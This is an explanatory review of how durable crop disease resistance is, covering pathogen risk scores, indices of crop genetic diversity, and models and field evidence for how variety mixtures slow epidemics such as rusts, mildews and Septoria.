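Partial resistance can also erode gradually. McDonald and Linde modeled a pathogen with five genes that counteract a plant's partial resistance. Each of the ten possible copies of these genes added 5 percentage points to the infected leaf area, up to 50 percent. Strains in such a population vary so much that a small annual rise in the average infected area is hard to notice, especially when the weather also changes the amount of disease.

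### Predicting a pathogen's capacity to evolve

McDonald and Linde proposed judging the pathogen before deciding how to use a gene. In their view, durability usually depends more on the pathogen population than on the resistance gene. Four traits raise the risk:

- A large population contains more mutants and loses fewer useful ones by chance.
- A high mutation rate produces new virulence more often.
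- High gene flow, the movement of genes between populations, carries virulence to new fields. Airborne rust spores can cross a continent, while many soilborne pathogens barely leave the field.
- Mixed reproduction combines the advantages of sex and cloning. Sexual reproduction brings virulence genes together in new combinations, and asexual reproduction then copies the most successful ones.

Selection also matters, but they left it out of the score because they assumed it would be strong wherever farmers grow uniform crops. They gave gene flow, reproduction and population size 1 to 3 points each, and mutation 1 or 2. For reproduction, a purely asexual pathogen scores 1, a purely sexual one 2 and a mixed one 3. The table compares some of their scores with the average time before previously resistant varieties suffered detectable damage.

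| Disease | Gene flow | Reproduction | Population | Mutation | Total | Years to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusarium wilt of tomato | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | more than 15 |
| Root-knot nematode of tomato | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1–3 |
| Wheat yellow rust | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4–6 |
| Rice blast | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 1–3 |
| Powdery mildew of barley and wheat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 4–6 |

For low-risk pathogens such as the Fusarium wilts, they recommend single major genes. For asexual pathogens that travel far, they prefer several genes in one plant. For pathogens that reproduce both sexually and asexually, they advise breeders to rely on partial resistance, and to renew it regularly if the spores also travel far.

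The evidence for the scores is modest. McDonald and Linde had enough data to compare predicted and observed risk for 34 combinations of crop and pathogen. Gene flow and mutation together had a rank correlation of 0.35 with observed risk, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation rose to 0.46 when they removed the root-knot nematode, which machinery and water may spread farther than its score implies. Reproduction had a weak negative correlation with observed risk, −0.32, contrary to their prediction. The mutation score was crude because few mutation rates were known, so they gave every bacterium a 2 and most other pathogens a 1. The observed times also excluded genes that had never failed, so *mlo* did not count against the high risk predicted for powdery mildew.

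García-Arenal and McDonald (2003), in *An Analysis of the Durability of Resistance to Plant Viruses*, applied a slightly altered version of the risk score to 35 combinations of crop and virus. They counted resistance as durable if nobody had reported a virus strain that overcame it or if it had worked for at least 25 years. All the resistance in use was durable in 24 of the 35 combinations. In the six where every form of resistance had failed, the average score was 7.5, significantly above the averages of 6.2 to 6.5 in the other groups. The score separated the 24 durable cases less well from all 11 in which at least one gene had failed. Lettuce resistance to turnip mosaic virus, for example, had no reported failures despite a score of 9.

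Later work on blackleg, a fungal disease of oilseed rape, fits the framework better. The fungus reproduces sexually every year and forms very large local populations. *Guiding deployment of resistance in cereals using evolutionary principles* contrasts major genes that failed within three to five years with partial resistance that kept working. According to *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg*, how quickly a major gene fails also depends on how much virulence reduces the fungus's fitness and on whether virulent strains exist before breeders release the gene.

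All these comparisons explain failures that had already happened. A harder test would be to score a pathogen before releasing a gene and then see whether the gene lasts as long as the score predicts. *Insight into the durability of plant resistance to aphids* notes that, apart from crops engineered to make Bt insecticidal proteins, nobody had documented the validity of advance predictions from durability models. The scores can also change as biologists learn more. McDonald and Linde treated yellow rust as asexual, but in China it also reproduces sexually, which would raise its total there from 7 to at least 9.

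Two comparisons suggest that breeders need to consider both the pathogen and the gene when judging how long resistance will last. The leaf rust gene *Lr13* failed within a few years in North America but lasted more than 20 years in Australia, where the fungus was less diverse. British tomato growers began using *Tm1* against tomato mosaic virus in 1966 and had lost its protection by 1968. A later gene against the same virus, *Tm2²*, was still effective after more than 25 years. Virus strains able to infect plants with *Tm2²* did appear, but they multiplied poorly in those plants and never became common.

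## Measuring the genetic diversity of planted crops

The number of registered varieties is a poor guide to how much of a crop one new pathogen race could attack. Registered varieties may share a resistance gene, and farmers may plant most of their land with only a few of them. In India, breeders released more than 60 varieties of fodder oats between 1976 and 2022. *Analyzing trends and future projections in fodder oats* reports that only 45 of these ever entered the seed supply chain, and that fewer than ten were in it at any one time until 2010–11.

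To judge exposure properly, a researcher needs to know which varieties farmers planted, how much land each covered, how closely related the varieties are and which resistance genes they carry. Most measures of crop diversity use only some of this information.

### Counts, area shares and effective numbers

Suppose a region grows four wheat varieties, A, B, C and D, on 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of its wheat land. The variety count is four, and it would still be four if A covered 97 percent. The share of the most popular variety is more informative, since it shows how much land is at risk if a pathogen race overcomes A's resistance, but it ignores how farmers divide the rest.

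The Simpson index is the sum of the squares of all the varieties' shares, here 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42. It equals the chance that two plants picked at random belong to the same variety. Its inverse, 1/0.42, or about 2.4, is the effective number of varieties, meaning that the region is as diverse as one with 2.4 equally common varieties.

The Shannon index is the sum of each share multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. For the four wheats it is 1.09, and raising *e* to that power gives an effective number of about 3.0. This is higher than the inverse Simpson number of 2.4 because the Shannon index gives more weight to minor varieties. The inverse Simpson number seems the better choice for disease risk, since large uniform areas matter most in an epidemic.

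Ecologists call these effective numbers Hill numbers. Chai, Pardey and Silverstein (2022), in *Scientific Selection*, prefer them to the raw indices because they change in proportion to diversity. If two new varieties replaced each existing one and split its area equally, both effective numbers would double, while the raw Shannon index would rise only from 1.09 to 1.78.

All these figures treat the four wheats as completely different. Now suppose that A, B and C rely on the same resistance gene, R1, and D relies on R2. The shares are then 90 and 10 percent, and the effective number of resistance types is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2. A single race with virulence for R1 could attack nine-tenths of the crop. (The same calculation gives about 1.2 to 1.3 effective types of cytoplasm for US corn in 1970.) A second region that grows just two wheats in equal amounts, one with R1 and the other with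 R2, has a lower variety count and lower effective numbers of varieties, but a higher effective number of resistance types:

| Region | Variety count | Shannon effective number | Inverse Simpson effective number | Effective number of resistance types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four wheats, three with R1 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Two wheats, one with R1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

### Pedigrees and DNA markers

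Researchers often do not know which resistance genes each variety carries, so they measure how closely the varieties are related. The coefficient of parentage is the expected share of genes that two varieties have in common because of shared ancestors. It runs from 0 for unrelated varieties to 1 for identical ones. Chai and colleagues calculated it from pedigrees, assuming that a variety gets half its genes from each parent, that the plants within each parent line are identical, and that landraces (traditional varieties that farmers selected and maintained themselves) are unrelated to one another.

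Two varieties bred from the same pair of unrelated parents have a coefficient of 0.5. If A and B are related in this way, the chance that a randomly chosen gene has the same origin in two random plants rises from 0.42 to 0.54. The increase of 0.12 comes from pairs with one plant of A and one of B (2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5). The effective number of varieties falls from 2.4 to about 1.9.

For disease, even this may be too optimistic. If one of the parents has R1 and the breeder discards all susceptible offspring, A and B will both have R1, but their coefficient will still be 0.5. Chai and colleagues concede that ignoring selection is unrealistic, though they cite a study of 454 wheats in which pedigrees and DNA gave similar estimates of relatedness. That study compared estimates for the whole genome, so it is weak evidence about a single gene that every breeder wants.

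Researchers can use DNA markers to compare varieties without knowing their pedigrees. A marker is a position in the genome where plants differ, and its alternative forms are called alleles. Nei's index of gene diversity is 1 minus the sum of the squared allele frequencies, averaged over many markers. Suppose variety D has one allele at a marker, and A, B and C have another. If each variety counts equally, the allele frequencies are 25 and 75 percent and the index for that marker is 0.375. Weighting the varieties by area changes the frequencies to 10 and 90 percent and lowers the index to 0.18.

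Most markers have no known effect on disease, so a crop can show high average diversity across its markers and still depend on one resistance gene. In a 2011 summary, FRB, France's foundation for biodiversity research, suggested that researchers could instead test stretches of DNA that contain genes of interest, or record traits such as disease resistance directly.

None of these measures includes the differences among plants of the same variety, which are small in a modern wheat variety but can be large in a landrace. Bonneuil and colleagues (2012), in *A new integrative indicator to assess crop genetic diversity*, therefore proposed an index, H<sub>T</sub>*, which combines the number of varieties, the share of the area planted with each, the genetic differences between them and the diversity within each. They found that diversity can fall even as the number of varieties rises if the new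 varieties are closely related, if they are uniform lines that replace varied landraces, or if one of them occupies most of the planted area.

### Trends among released varieties

Most studies of diversity trends group varieties by decade of release. *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* summarizes a meta-analysis of 44 such papers on eight field crops, more than half of them on wheat. Marker diversity fell by about 6 percent in the 1960s, around the time short-strawed cereals came into use, and later recovered. The meta-analysis found no steady decline under modern breeding, but it left out landraces, so it could not show how much diversity disappeared when farmers stopped growing them.

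Trends in genetic diversity differ between crops. Dutch tomato varieties have become about nine times as diverse since the 1960s, while French durum wheat has become less diverse. In slides on 252 durum landraces and registered varieties, INRAE, the French agricultural research institute, reported a Nei index of 0.56 for the landraces, 0.49 for varieties from the 1980s and 0.40 for those after 1990. Sthapit, Ruff and colleagues (2022) compared 753 US wheats in *Population structure and genetic diversity of U.S. wheat varieties* and found no evidence that diversity declined after the first semidwarf (short-strawed) variety in 1961.

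In Canadian wheat, *Genome-wide reduction of genetic diversity in wheat breeding* found 17 percent less marker variation in the 20 most recent varieties than in the 20 earliest. The study counted alleles, and most of the lost alleles had been present in only a few early varieties. Losing such rare alleles would lower Nei's index much less, because an allele found in one variety out of 20 adds less than 0.1 to the index at its marker, compared with 0.5 for a pair of equally common alleles. A breeder may care more about the allele count, since a rare allele could provide the resistance needed against the next pathogen race.

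### Trends in farmers' fields

A study of newly released varieties can miss what is actually grown, because farmers may ignore most new varieties or keep old ones for decades. Researchers studying French bread wheat combined records of planted area with data from 35 genetic markers in 1,104 varieties and estimates of the diversity within landraces. The number of varieties planted rose between 1912 and 2006, despite a drop from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. According to FRB, Nei's index did not rise with the number of varieties, and H<sub>T</sub>* fell sharply.

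Most of the fall in the genetic diversity of French wheat came before 1964, by which time uniform modern lines had replaced all the landraces. In 1912, landraces still covered 85 percent of the wheat land in the southwest and around the edges of the main grain regions. Bonnin, Bonneuil and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the decrease in the genetic diversity of wheat in France*, identified two further causes. Late in the century, départements increasingly grew the same varieties, and the varieties themselves became more alike.

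The size of the early fall is in doubt. *A new integrative indicator to assess crop genetic diversity?*, a critique of the index, identified two errors in it and rejected the conclusions drawn from it. The index combined a figure weighted by area with one that was not. More seriously, it exaggerated the diversity of the landraces by, in effect, counting part of that diversity twice.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every landrace once had two alleles in equal numbers. Nei's index for the crop would be 0.5, all from diversity within landraces. Suppose also that each stored sample has since shrunk to a single line with only one of the alleles. Differences between the samples would now give an index of about 0.5 again. Bonneuil and colleagues added an estimate of the original diversity within landraces to a between-sample figure like this one. In the extreme case, that would double the true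 value.

This error cannot explain changes after 1964, when no landraces remained in the data. A separate study, *Application of a partitioning procedure based on Rao quadratic entropy index*, also found that the wheats French farmers sowed became more similar between 1981 and 2006. It used the Rao index, the average genetic difference between two plants picked at random from the planted area. French wheat therefore probably became more uniform late in the century. Diversity also fell before 1964, but by less than H<sub>T</sub>* implied.

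American wheat shows the opposite trend. Chai and colleagues compiled the planted areas and pedigrees of 1,353 varieties from 1919 to 2019. The top five covered 88 percent of the wheat land in 1919 but only 34 percent by 1964. The number of major varieties rose from 33 to 186 over the century, even though the total area eventually shrank. Diversity increased in all the larger wheat states, even after allowing for relatedness among varieties. In an average year, Washington's winter wheat was as diverse as 6.7 equally common, unrelated varieties, and Wyoming's was as diverse as 3.2.

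Farmers also replaced their wheat varieties much faster. The average age of the varieties in the field, weighted by area, fell from 36.4 years to 9.3. Varieties less than five years old covered 1.3 percent of the land in 1919 and 36 percent in 2019. Fast replacement gives a pathogen less time to adapt to any one variety, though it helps little if the new varieties have the same resistance genes as the old.

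The contrast with France comes partly from the method. The coefficient of parentage treats all plants of an old variety as identical, so the American study could not measure the loss of diversity within varieties, which accounts for most of the French decline. The starting points also differed, because a few wheats already dominated the United States in 1919, while many French farmers still grew a wide range of local landraces.

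### Diversity within and between places

Diversity can rise in every region while the regions become more alike. Khoury, Bjorkman and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing homogeneity in global food supplies and the implications for food security*, found this pattern for crops rather than varieties, using United Nations data on 52 crops and crop groups in the food supplies of 152 countries from 1961 to 2009. The typical country came to eat a larger number of these crops and to depend less on its main one, but the average similarity between countries' food supplies rose by 35.7 percent. Wheat, rice, soybean and palm oil grew in importance, while millets, sorghum, yams and cassava declined.

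For example, suppose one country eats only rice and another only millet, and both later switch to equal amounts of rice and wheat. Each country now eats two crops instead of one, but the countries together still eat only two, and neither eats millet. A wheat epidemic would now affect both countries.

Khoury and colleagues measured the diversity of species in food supplies, including imports, not the diversity of varieties or resistance genes. People in a country could eat more kinds of crops while its farmers planted fewer varieties of wheat. Chai and colleagues separated local from national diversity by splitting their US total into two factors, the average effective number of varieties within a state and the effective number of states with distinct wheats. Both generally rose. In France, diversity between départements shrank as farmers in different départements adopted the same varieties.

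### Gaps in the data

FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, collected country reports for its second world survey of plant genetic resources, but could not draw firm conclusions from them about diversity on farms since 1996. Even rich countries have patchy records of what farmers plant. Records of certified seed sales are the easiest to obtain, but they leave out grain that farmers save from their harvest and sow.

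Surveys of farmers can include saved seed, but their results depend on who replies. AHDB's *Planting and Variety Survey* (2026) received 1,126 valid responses, from farms covering about 5 percent of the UK's cereal and oilseed area. That sample may be large enough to track the leading varieties, but it could easily miss minor ones.

In the United States, the agriculture department reported wheat areas by variety for 42 states every five years until 1984. For later years, Chai and colleagues had to rely on figures from individual states. Only 16 states still supplied them from 2000 on, though these had 89 percent of the wheat area in 2019. Chai and colleagues filled in missing years by assuming steady change between the years they had, but real changes can be abrupt. USDA NASS's *Colorado Winter Wheat Varieties* (2026) reports that Amplify SF, the most popular wheat for the 2026 harvest, had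 been fourth the year before. The leading wheat also changed in Texas, to TAM 204, according to USDA NASS's *Texas Wheat Varieties* (2026). A wheat growers' committee paid for the Colorado survey, and the state wheat commission paid for a similar one in Oklahoma, so the surveys may stop if these groups lose interest.

Farmers may also not know which variety they are growing, especially if they got the seed from a neighbor. A laboratory can identify a variety by comparing its DNA with reference samples, but someone has to collect plants from many fields and keep the reference collection complete. Stored samples are an uncertain guide to past diversity because they also depend on which plants were collected. *Population genomics of Aosta Valley rye landraces* found less diversity in rye collected in the Italian Alps in 2000 than in rye from the 1980s. The collectors may not have returned to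 the same places, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects a real loss.

Pedigrees have gaps too, because seed companies often keep the parents of their varieties secret. If a researcher treats unknown parents as unrelated, two varieties with the same secret parent will look more different than they are, and the researcher will overestimate the crop's diversity. For disease, the most useful information is which resistance genes each variety carries, but this can be missing even for a major crop in a rich country. Niab, for example, had not tested every British wheat for Yr15 when that gene failed.

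## How mixing host plants slows an epidemic

A rust spore that lands on a plant it cannot infect produces no new spores. In a field of one susceptible variety, few spores are lost this way, but in a mixture most may be, and the loss recurs in every cycle of infection. This dilution of susceptible plants is usually the main reason mixtures have less disease. Resistant plants can also block spores, change how damp the crop stays and fill the space that sick plants leave, and harmless races of the rust can strengthen the defenses of the plants they land on.

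### Leonard's model of dilution

In 1969 K. J. Leonard, a plant pathologist working on stem rust of oats, derived how much dilution should slow an epidemic. Garrett and Mundt (1999) use his result as the starting point for their theory of mixtures in *Epidemiology in Mixed Host Populations*. Leonard's model assumes a single pathogen race, one susceptible variety, one immune variety and spores that scatter at random over the whole field.

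Let *R* be the number of new lesions that each lesion produces per cycle in a pure stand of the susceptible variety. If susceptible plants make up a fraction *m* of a mixture, only that fraction of the spores reaches them, and each lesion produces *mR* new ones. After *n* cycles, disease has multiplied *R*<sup>n</sup>-fold in the pure stand and (*mR*)<sup>n</sup>-fold in the mixture. If both stands started with the same amount of disease per susceptible plant, a susceptible plant in the mixture therefore has *m*<sup>n</sup> times as much disease as one in the pure stand.

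With *R* = 8 and *m* = 1/4, each lesion produces eight new lesions in the pure stand and two in the mixture. Over five cycles, disease multiplies 32,768-fold in the pure stand and 32-fold in the mixture. If fewer than one plant in eight were susceptible, each lesion would produce fewer than one new lesion on average, and the epidemic would die out.

The mixture's advantage grows with every cycle, so in the model mixing helps most against diseases that reproduce many times in a season. The model also predicts that each added component helps less than the one before. The logarithm of growth per cycle is ln *R* + ln *m*, so each halving of the susceptible share *m* slows the disease by the same amount. If each race can attack only one component, going from one component to two helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight.

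Burdon and Chilvers (1977) tested the relationship in *Controlled environment experiments on epidemic rates of barley mildew in different mixtures*, using barley, wheat and a mildew that infects only the barley. The epidemic's growth rate changed with the logarithm of barley's share, as the model predicts. *Rates of increase of barley mildew in mixed stands* reports that in small field plots, too, mildew increased faster where barley made up more of the stand.

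### Spores that land on the plant that produced them

In a real field, many spores fall on the plant that produced them, which they can infect, rather than scattering at random. Pathologists call this autoinfection. If a fraction *a* of spores land on their own plant and the rest scatter over the field, each lesion produces *R*(*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*) new ones. The table uses the same *R* = 8 and *m* = 1/4.

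| Fraction of spores landing on the same plant (*a*) | New lesions per lesion | Growth over five cycles | Disease compared with the pure stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32-fold | 0.1 percent |
| 1/2 | 5 | 3,125-fold | 9.5 percent |
| 9/10 | 7.4 | about 22,200-fold | 68 percent |

The multiplier cannot fall below *aR*, however few susceptible plants the field contains. When half the spores stay on the same plant, each lesion still produces at least four new ones, and disease builds up on an infected plant until little healthy leaf is left.

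The value of *a* depends on plant size and on how steeply the number of spores falls with distance. Most studies neglect autoinfection, according to *High levels of auto-infection in plant pathogens favour short latent periods*, although it is common in diseases with many cycles per season. Lannou, Soubeyrand and colleagues (2008), in *Autoinfection in wheat leaf rust epidemics*, estimated that a single lesion produced 50 to 200 others by autoinfection within one generation. Mixtures still work well against rusts, probably because rust lesions also send many spores to other plants, while the new lesions on one leaf soon compete for the same tissue.

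### Barriers and the canopy

In Leonard's model, immune plants slow an epidemic only because the spores that land on them are lost. A real immune plant may also catch spores that would have passed over bare ground to a susceptible plant. Burdon and Chilvers used control stands to separate the two effects, and attributed most of the slower growth of mildew to the lower density of susceptible plants.

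Barriers may matter more for pathogens that spread only between neighboring plants, such as *Phytophthora*, whose swimming spores travel through wet soil. *Assessing the effectiveness of barrier allocation strategies against the propagation of phytopathogens* (2025) models this spread with percolation theory, the mathematics of connected paths through a partly filled grid. On a large square grid where each plant can infect only its four nearest neighbors, an outbreak can cross the field only if susceptible plants fill more than about 59 percent of the positions. A farmer could get below this threshold by leaving some positions empty, but that would reduce yield, so the study models filling them with a more resistant variety.

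In this result, short-range spread makes mixing more effective, which seems to contradict the argument about autoinfection. The models differ in what they measure, since percolation models of this kind record whether a plant is infected, not how badly. A mixture could confine a disease to a few clusters of plants and still do little to reduce its severity there.

Resistant plants can block more disease when they are taller than their susceptible neighbours. Septoria tritici blotch, a leaf disease of wheat, spreads upward and outward in raindrops that splash off infected leaves. *Mixing wheat varieties with contrasted architecture to reduce Septoria tritici blotch* reports that short susceptible wheat had 68 percent less disease among tall resistant plants than in a pure stand, and 53 percent less than in a conventional mixture.

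A plant that stands above its neighbors also gets more wind and sun, so dew dries sooner and spores have less time to infect it. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) studied this effect in *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures*. They sowed one row of a tall, blast-susceptible rice variety after every four rows of a hybrid 35 to 40 centimeters shorter. Blast on the taller rice fell by more than 90 percent. Drier panicles plausibly explain part of the drop, but the tall plants were also a minority in the field, so dilution would have protected them even if they had stayed wet.

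### Resistance induced by harmless races

After a plant stops an avirulent spore, the tissue around the attempted infection temporarily resists even races that can normally infect the plant. This rarely happens in a pure stand, where most spores come from plants of the same variety and are virulent on it. In a mixture, a susceptible plant also receives spores from neighbors of other varieties, and some of these spores belong to races it can stop.

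*Use of multiline cultivars and cultivar mixtures for disease management* (Mundt, 2002) reports that induced resistance accounted for about 30 percent of the reduction in yellow rust in one set of wheat mixtures. In barley mildew, it contributed more late in the epidemic, when there were enough spores for different races to meet on the same leaf. It contributes nothing if only one race is present, so experiments with a single race and an immune component may underestimate how much a practical mixture can reduce disease.

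Pathogen strains also adapt to a variety's other genes, as well as its major resistance genes, and do less well when they land on a different variety. Researchers estimated that this effect made up about a quarter of the total reduction in barley mildew by comparing mixtures whose components had the same resistance gene with mixtures whose components had different ones. A multiline would mostly lack this benefit because its lines are nearly identical.

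### Compensation by healthy plants

A healthy plant takes light, water and nutrients that a sick neighbor leaves unused. Wheat compensates in this way by growing extra tillers, the side shoots that bear ears. The resistant variety then occupies a larger part of the canopy, and the average amount of disease falls. Mundt reports that compensation explained a very large part of the reduction in some wheat mixtures with yellow rust.

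In a few of these mixtures, however, the susceptible variety was the stronger competitor, took over space and raised the overall severity of the disease. A later study used other races of the pathogen, and every variety in the mixtures was susceptible to at least one of them. Differences in tillering had almost no effect on disease in that study, probably because disease held back whichever variety became most common.

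Compensation can protect the harvest even when it does not reduce disease. Soybean trials compared lines susceptible or resistant to *Phytophthora sojae*, a soil-borne pathogen. In mixtures, the susceptible lines lost up to 35 percent of their yield, but at four of six locations the resistant lines fully made up the loss. A mixture's yield is therefore not a reliable measure of how well it controls disease.

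### Neighbors that alter a plant's immunity

Plants can also change each other's resistance before any disease spreads. For *Plant neighbour-modulated susceptibility to pathogens in intraspecific mixtures* (2021), Pélissier, Buendia and colleagues grew rice and durum wheat beside other varieties of the same species and inoculated the plants by hand. In a few cases, a healthy neighbor made a plant more or less susceptible.

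A larger greenhouse experiment showed that such effects are fairly common. In *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility*, Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues (2023) tested 201 pairs of rice or durum wheat genotypes and measured disease before the pathogen could spread between plants. In 23 pairs, or 11 percent, the neighbor significantly changed the susceptibility of at least one plant. All ten affected wheat pairs had less leaf rust, but 11 of the 13 affected rice pairs had more blast, by as much as 67 percent. Field mixtures of rice usually have less blast than pure stands, so either dilution outweighs the harmful effect or the effect is weaker outdoors.

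Disease severity depends more on the particular pair of varieties than on whether the neighbor generally reduces disease. In bread wheat with Septoria, Mathieu, Chloup and colleagues (2025), in *Plant-plant interactions modulate wheat severity to Septoria Tritici Blotch*, attributed 17.4 percent of the variation in dead leaf area to the specific combination of plant and neighbor. The neighbor's identity alone explained 4.3 percent, and the plant's own identity 14.6 percent. The variety Venezio had 40 percent less disease when it grew with the variety Soissons. The reduction persisted when the researchers kept the two varieties' roots from touching, and they suspect that phenolic compounds released into the soil by roots carry a signal between the plants.

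Other root interactions weaken a plant's defenses. *Early root-root interactions weaken foliar defense responses against Septoria tritici blotch* (2025) describes a durum wheat mixture in which plants activated their defense genes later than in a pure stand and became more susceptible. Competition between contrasting root systems may be the cause.

It is uncertain how much of this happens in a farmer's field. In *Exploring the Transcriptional Responses of Wheat to Sowing Density and Cultivar Mixtures*, Mathieu, Chloup and colleagues (2026) grew two varieties of bread wheat and two lines of durum wheat in outdoor plots of 0.8 square meters and measured the activity of 96 genes. Mixing changed the activity of three genes in the durum wheat and none in the bread wheats, Venezio and Soissons, which had interacted in the greenhouse. Sowing density had a greater effect. With only two plots per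 treatment each year, the experiment could have missed small changes, but it gives breeders little reason yet to choose mixture components by their effect on a neighbor's immunity.

### What Leonard's model leaves out

The most important omission is that leaves fill up with lesions. Suppose susceptible plants have no healthy tissue left once disease has multiplied 10,000-fold. In the earlier example, the pure stand reaches this limit in the fifth cycle. By then, disease in the mixture with *a* = 1/2 has multiplied 3,125-fold, so the mixture has 69 percent less disease. One cycle later it reaches the limit too, and the difference disappears. Disease levels in pure stands and mixtures also tend to diverge and then converge in real fields, so the measured benefit depends on when researchers take the measurement. A delay can still save yield, because leaves that stay green longer fill more grain.

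Mundt gives the example of wheat stem rust, which often starts late in the season and then increases rapidly. In plots with 40 percent susceptible plants, Leonard's model predicted 75 percent less disease than in the pure stand. A logistic model, in which disease growth slows as healthy tissue runs out, predicted a 26 percent reduction, very close to the one observed. Spells of weather unfavorable to the pathogen can bring results closer to Leonard's prediction by keeping the disease well below its limit.

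Most fields also contain several races. In a half-and-half mixture of plants with resistance gene R1 and plants with R2, race 1 and race 2 can each infect half the plants. If each lesion again produces eight new ones per cycle in a pure susceptible stand, and there is no autoinfection, each of these races multiplies fourfold per cycle in the mixture. Both varieties benefit, whereas in Leonard's mixture only the susceptible variety could, because the other was immune. Race 1,2 can infect every plant, so dilution does not slow it and it multiplies eightfold. If it starts as one spore in a thousand, it will make up about 3 percent of the population after five cycles.

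Many races fall between these cases and infect one variety much better than another. *How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?* (2014) models two varieties and two pathogen strains, with a separate transmission rate for each of the four combinations. If a strain infects both varieties equally well, mixing them does not slow it.

Partial resistance also weakens dilution. If the more resistant variety is *z* times as susceptible as the other, Garrett and Mundt replace *m* with *m* + (1 − *m*)*z*. With *m* = 1/4 and *z* = 1/2, each lesion produces five new ones instead of two, the same number as when half of all spores stay on the plant that produced them. The more resistant variety also receives more spores than when grown alone and may become more diseased. A fair test therefore compares the mixture with the average of its components in pure stands, weighted by their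 shares, not just with the most susceptible component.

How susceptible a plant is and how much disease it passes on are separate traits. *Damping-off epidemics, contact structure, and disease transmission in mixed-species populations* (2005) measured both in seedlings of two species, of which mustard was the more resistant. Disease spread between the species more easily than expected, and the study concludes that a species with little disease when grown alone can spread a lot of it in a mixture.

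Finally, the model assumes that all spores after the first infections come from within the field. Spores that blow in from elsewhere land on a susceptible plant just as often no matter what grows beside it. In one region of Ecuador where farmers grow potatoes all year, outside spores apparently hid any effect of potato mixtures on late blight. At a site farther from commercial potato fields, mixing worked better.

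### Conditions that favor mixtures

Garrett and Mundt identified five traits that should make mixing more effective. Small plants and a shallow dispersal gradient, in which spore numbers fall slowly with distance, reduce autoinfection. Small lesions help because a lesion that keeps expanding can spread across a susceptible plant without releasing spores. A short generation time allows more cycles of dilution. Strong host specialization means a strain able to infect one component is likely to fail on another. The table gives their ratings for eight diseases.

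| Disease | Small plants | Shallow gradient | Small lesions | Short generation | Strong specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice blast | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wheat powdery mildew | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wheat leaf rust | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Wheat yellow rust | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Potato late blight | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Coffee rust | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
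| Bacterial spot of pepper | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Septoria tritici blotch | yes | no | no | no | no |

Few experiments compare diseases directly. One group tested the effect of lesion size by growing wheat mixtures with either leaf rust or yellow rust, keeping the environment and generation time the same. Mixing reduced leaf rust, which has small lesions, about twice as much as yellow rust. In a field study the reductions were about equal, but the researchers had chosen those mixtures to resist yellow rust.

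Nobody knows how much weight each trait deserves, so the table cannot be used to rank diseases with mixed ratings. Potato late blight has two unfavorable traits, large host plants and expanding lesions, but Garrett and Mundt (2000) showed in *Host Diversity Can Reduce Potato Late Blight Severity* that mixing can reduce it. The disease's short generations and far-traveling spores may compensate. Results vary even for cereal powdery mildew, which has all five favorable traits, with Mundt citing reductions from 4 to 89 percent. The components of a mixture must also carry resistance genes that work against the local races, which the British blend of two Yr15 wheats did not in 2025.

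### Initial infections and plot size

How finely a farmer needs to mix host plants depends on whether disease starts at one point or across the field. Mundt and Leonard (1985), in *Effect of Host Genotype Unit Area on Epidemic Development of Crown Rust*, varied the size of the patches in mixtures of immune and susceptible oats and started epidemics either at one point or across the whole plot. Mundt's review of this and similar work on rusts concludes that patch size made little difference when disease began at a single point, but that larger patches made the mixture less effective when infection was widespread from the start. A widespread infection puts spores in nearly every susceptible patch, where disease can multiply without crossing any immune plants. Disease that starts at one point has to cross immune plants to reach the rest of the field.

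Small plots tend to understate how much mixing can slow an epidemic. Researchers usually plant a susceptible pure stand nearby for comparison, and its spores drift into the mixture. They also often apply many spores to ensure that disease develops, so the pathogen goes through fewer cycles before lesions fill the leaves. Early studies followed the spread of rust for only two meters or less. When Mundt and a colleague tracked yellow rust of wheat over 33 meters, the epidemic accelerated as it moved, and did so more in the pure stand than in the mixture. The gap between them would therefore widen in a larger field.

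Two studies of rust in closely related trees got different results. Mixing clones reduced rust by at least 50 percent in willow, but by at most 10 percent for most of the season in poplar. The willow plots covered at least half a hectare, contained five or six clones and became infected naturally. The poplar plots measured 2.8 by 3 meters, contained three clones and received a heavy dose of spores. The resistance genes may also have differed in effectiveness, so plot size is only one possible explanation for the difference.

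In small-plot studies reviewed by Garrett and Mundt, mixtures reduced disease by about 50 percent on average, well below the reductions in large plantings of mixed rice in China. If many farmers in a region grow mixtures, each field also receives fewer spores from outside, which should make every mixture more effective. However, Mundt warns that researchers tend to publish successes and leave failures unpublished, which would exaggerate the benefit at any scale.

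### Splash-borne, soil-borne and insect-borne diseases

Rain splash carries Septoria spores only a short way, so *Using wheat cultivar mixtures as a control method against Septoria tritici blotch* predicts that mixtures will have rather little effect on the disease. In trials that Mathieu and colleagues cite in their 2025 talk, 82 percent of bread wheat mixtures reduced susceptibility to Septoria, but the average reduction was only 14 percent. Mundt describes mixtures of partially resistant wheats that had less Septoria in one year and more in another. Bacterial blights of rice and beans, which also spread by splash, have responded less to mixing than cereal rusts and mildews.

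A farmer can partly offset short-range spread by sowing fewer susceptible plants. The four-year field study in *Protective effects of a wheat cultivar mixture against splash-dispersed septoria tritici blotch* used one susceptible plant to three resistant ones instead of the usual equal shares. If 80 percent of spores stayed on the same plant and *R* were 8, this change would raise the predicted reduction after five cycles from 41 to 56 percent.

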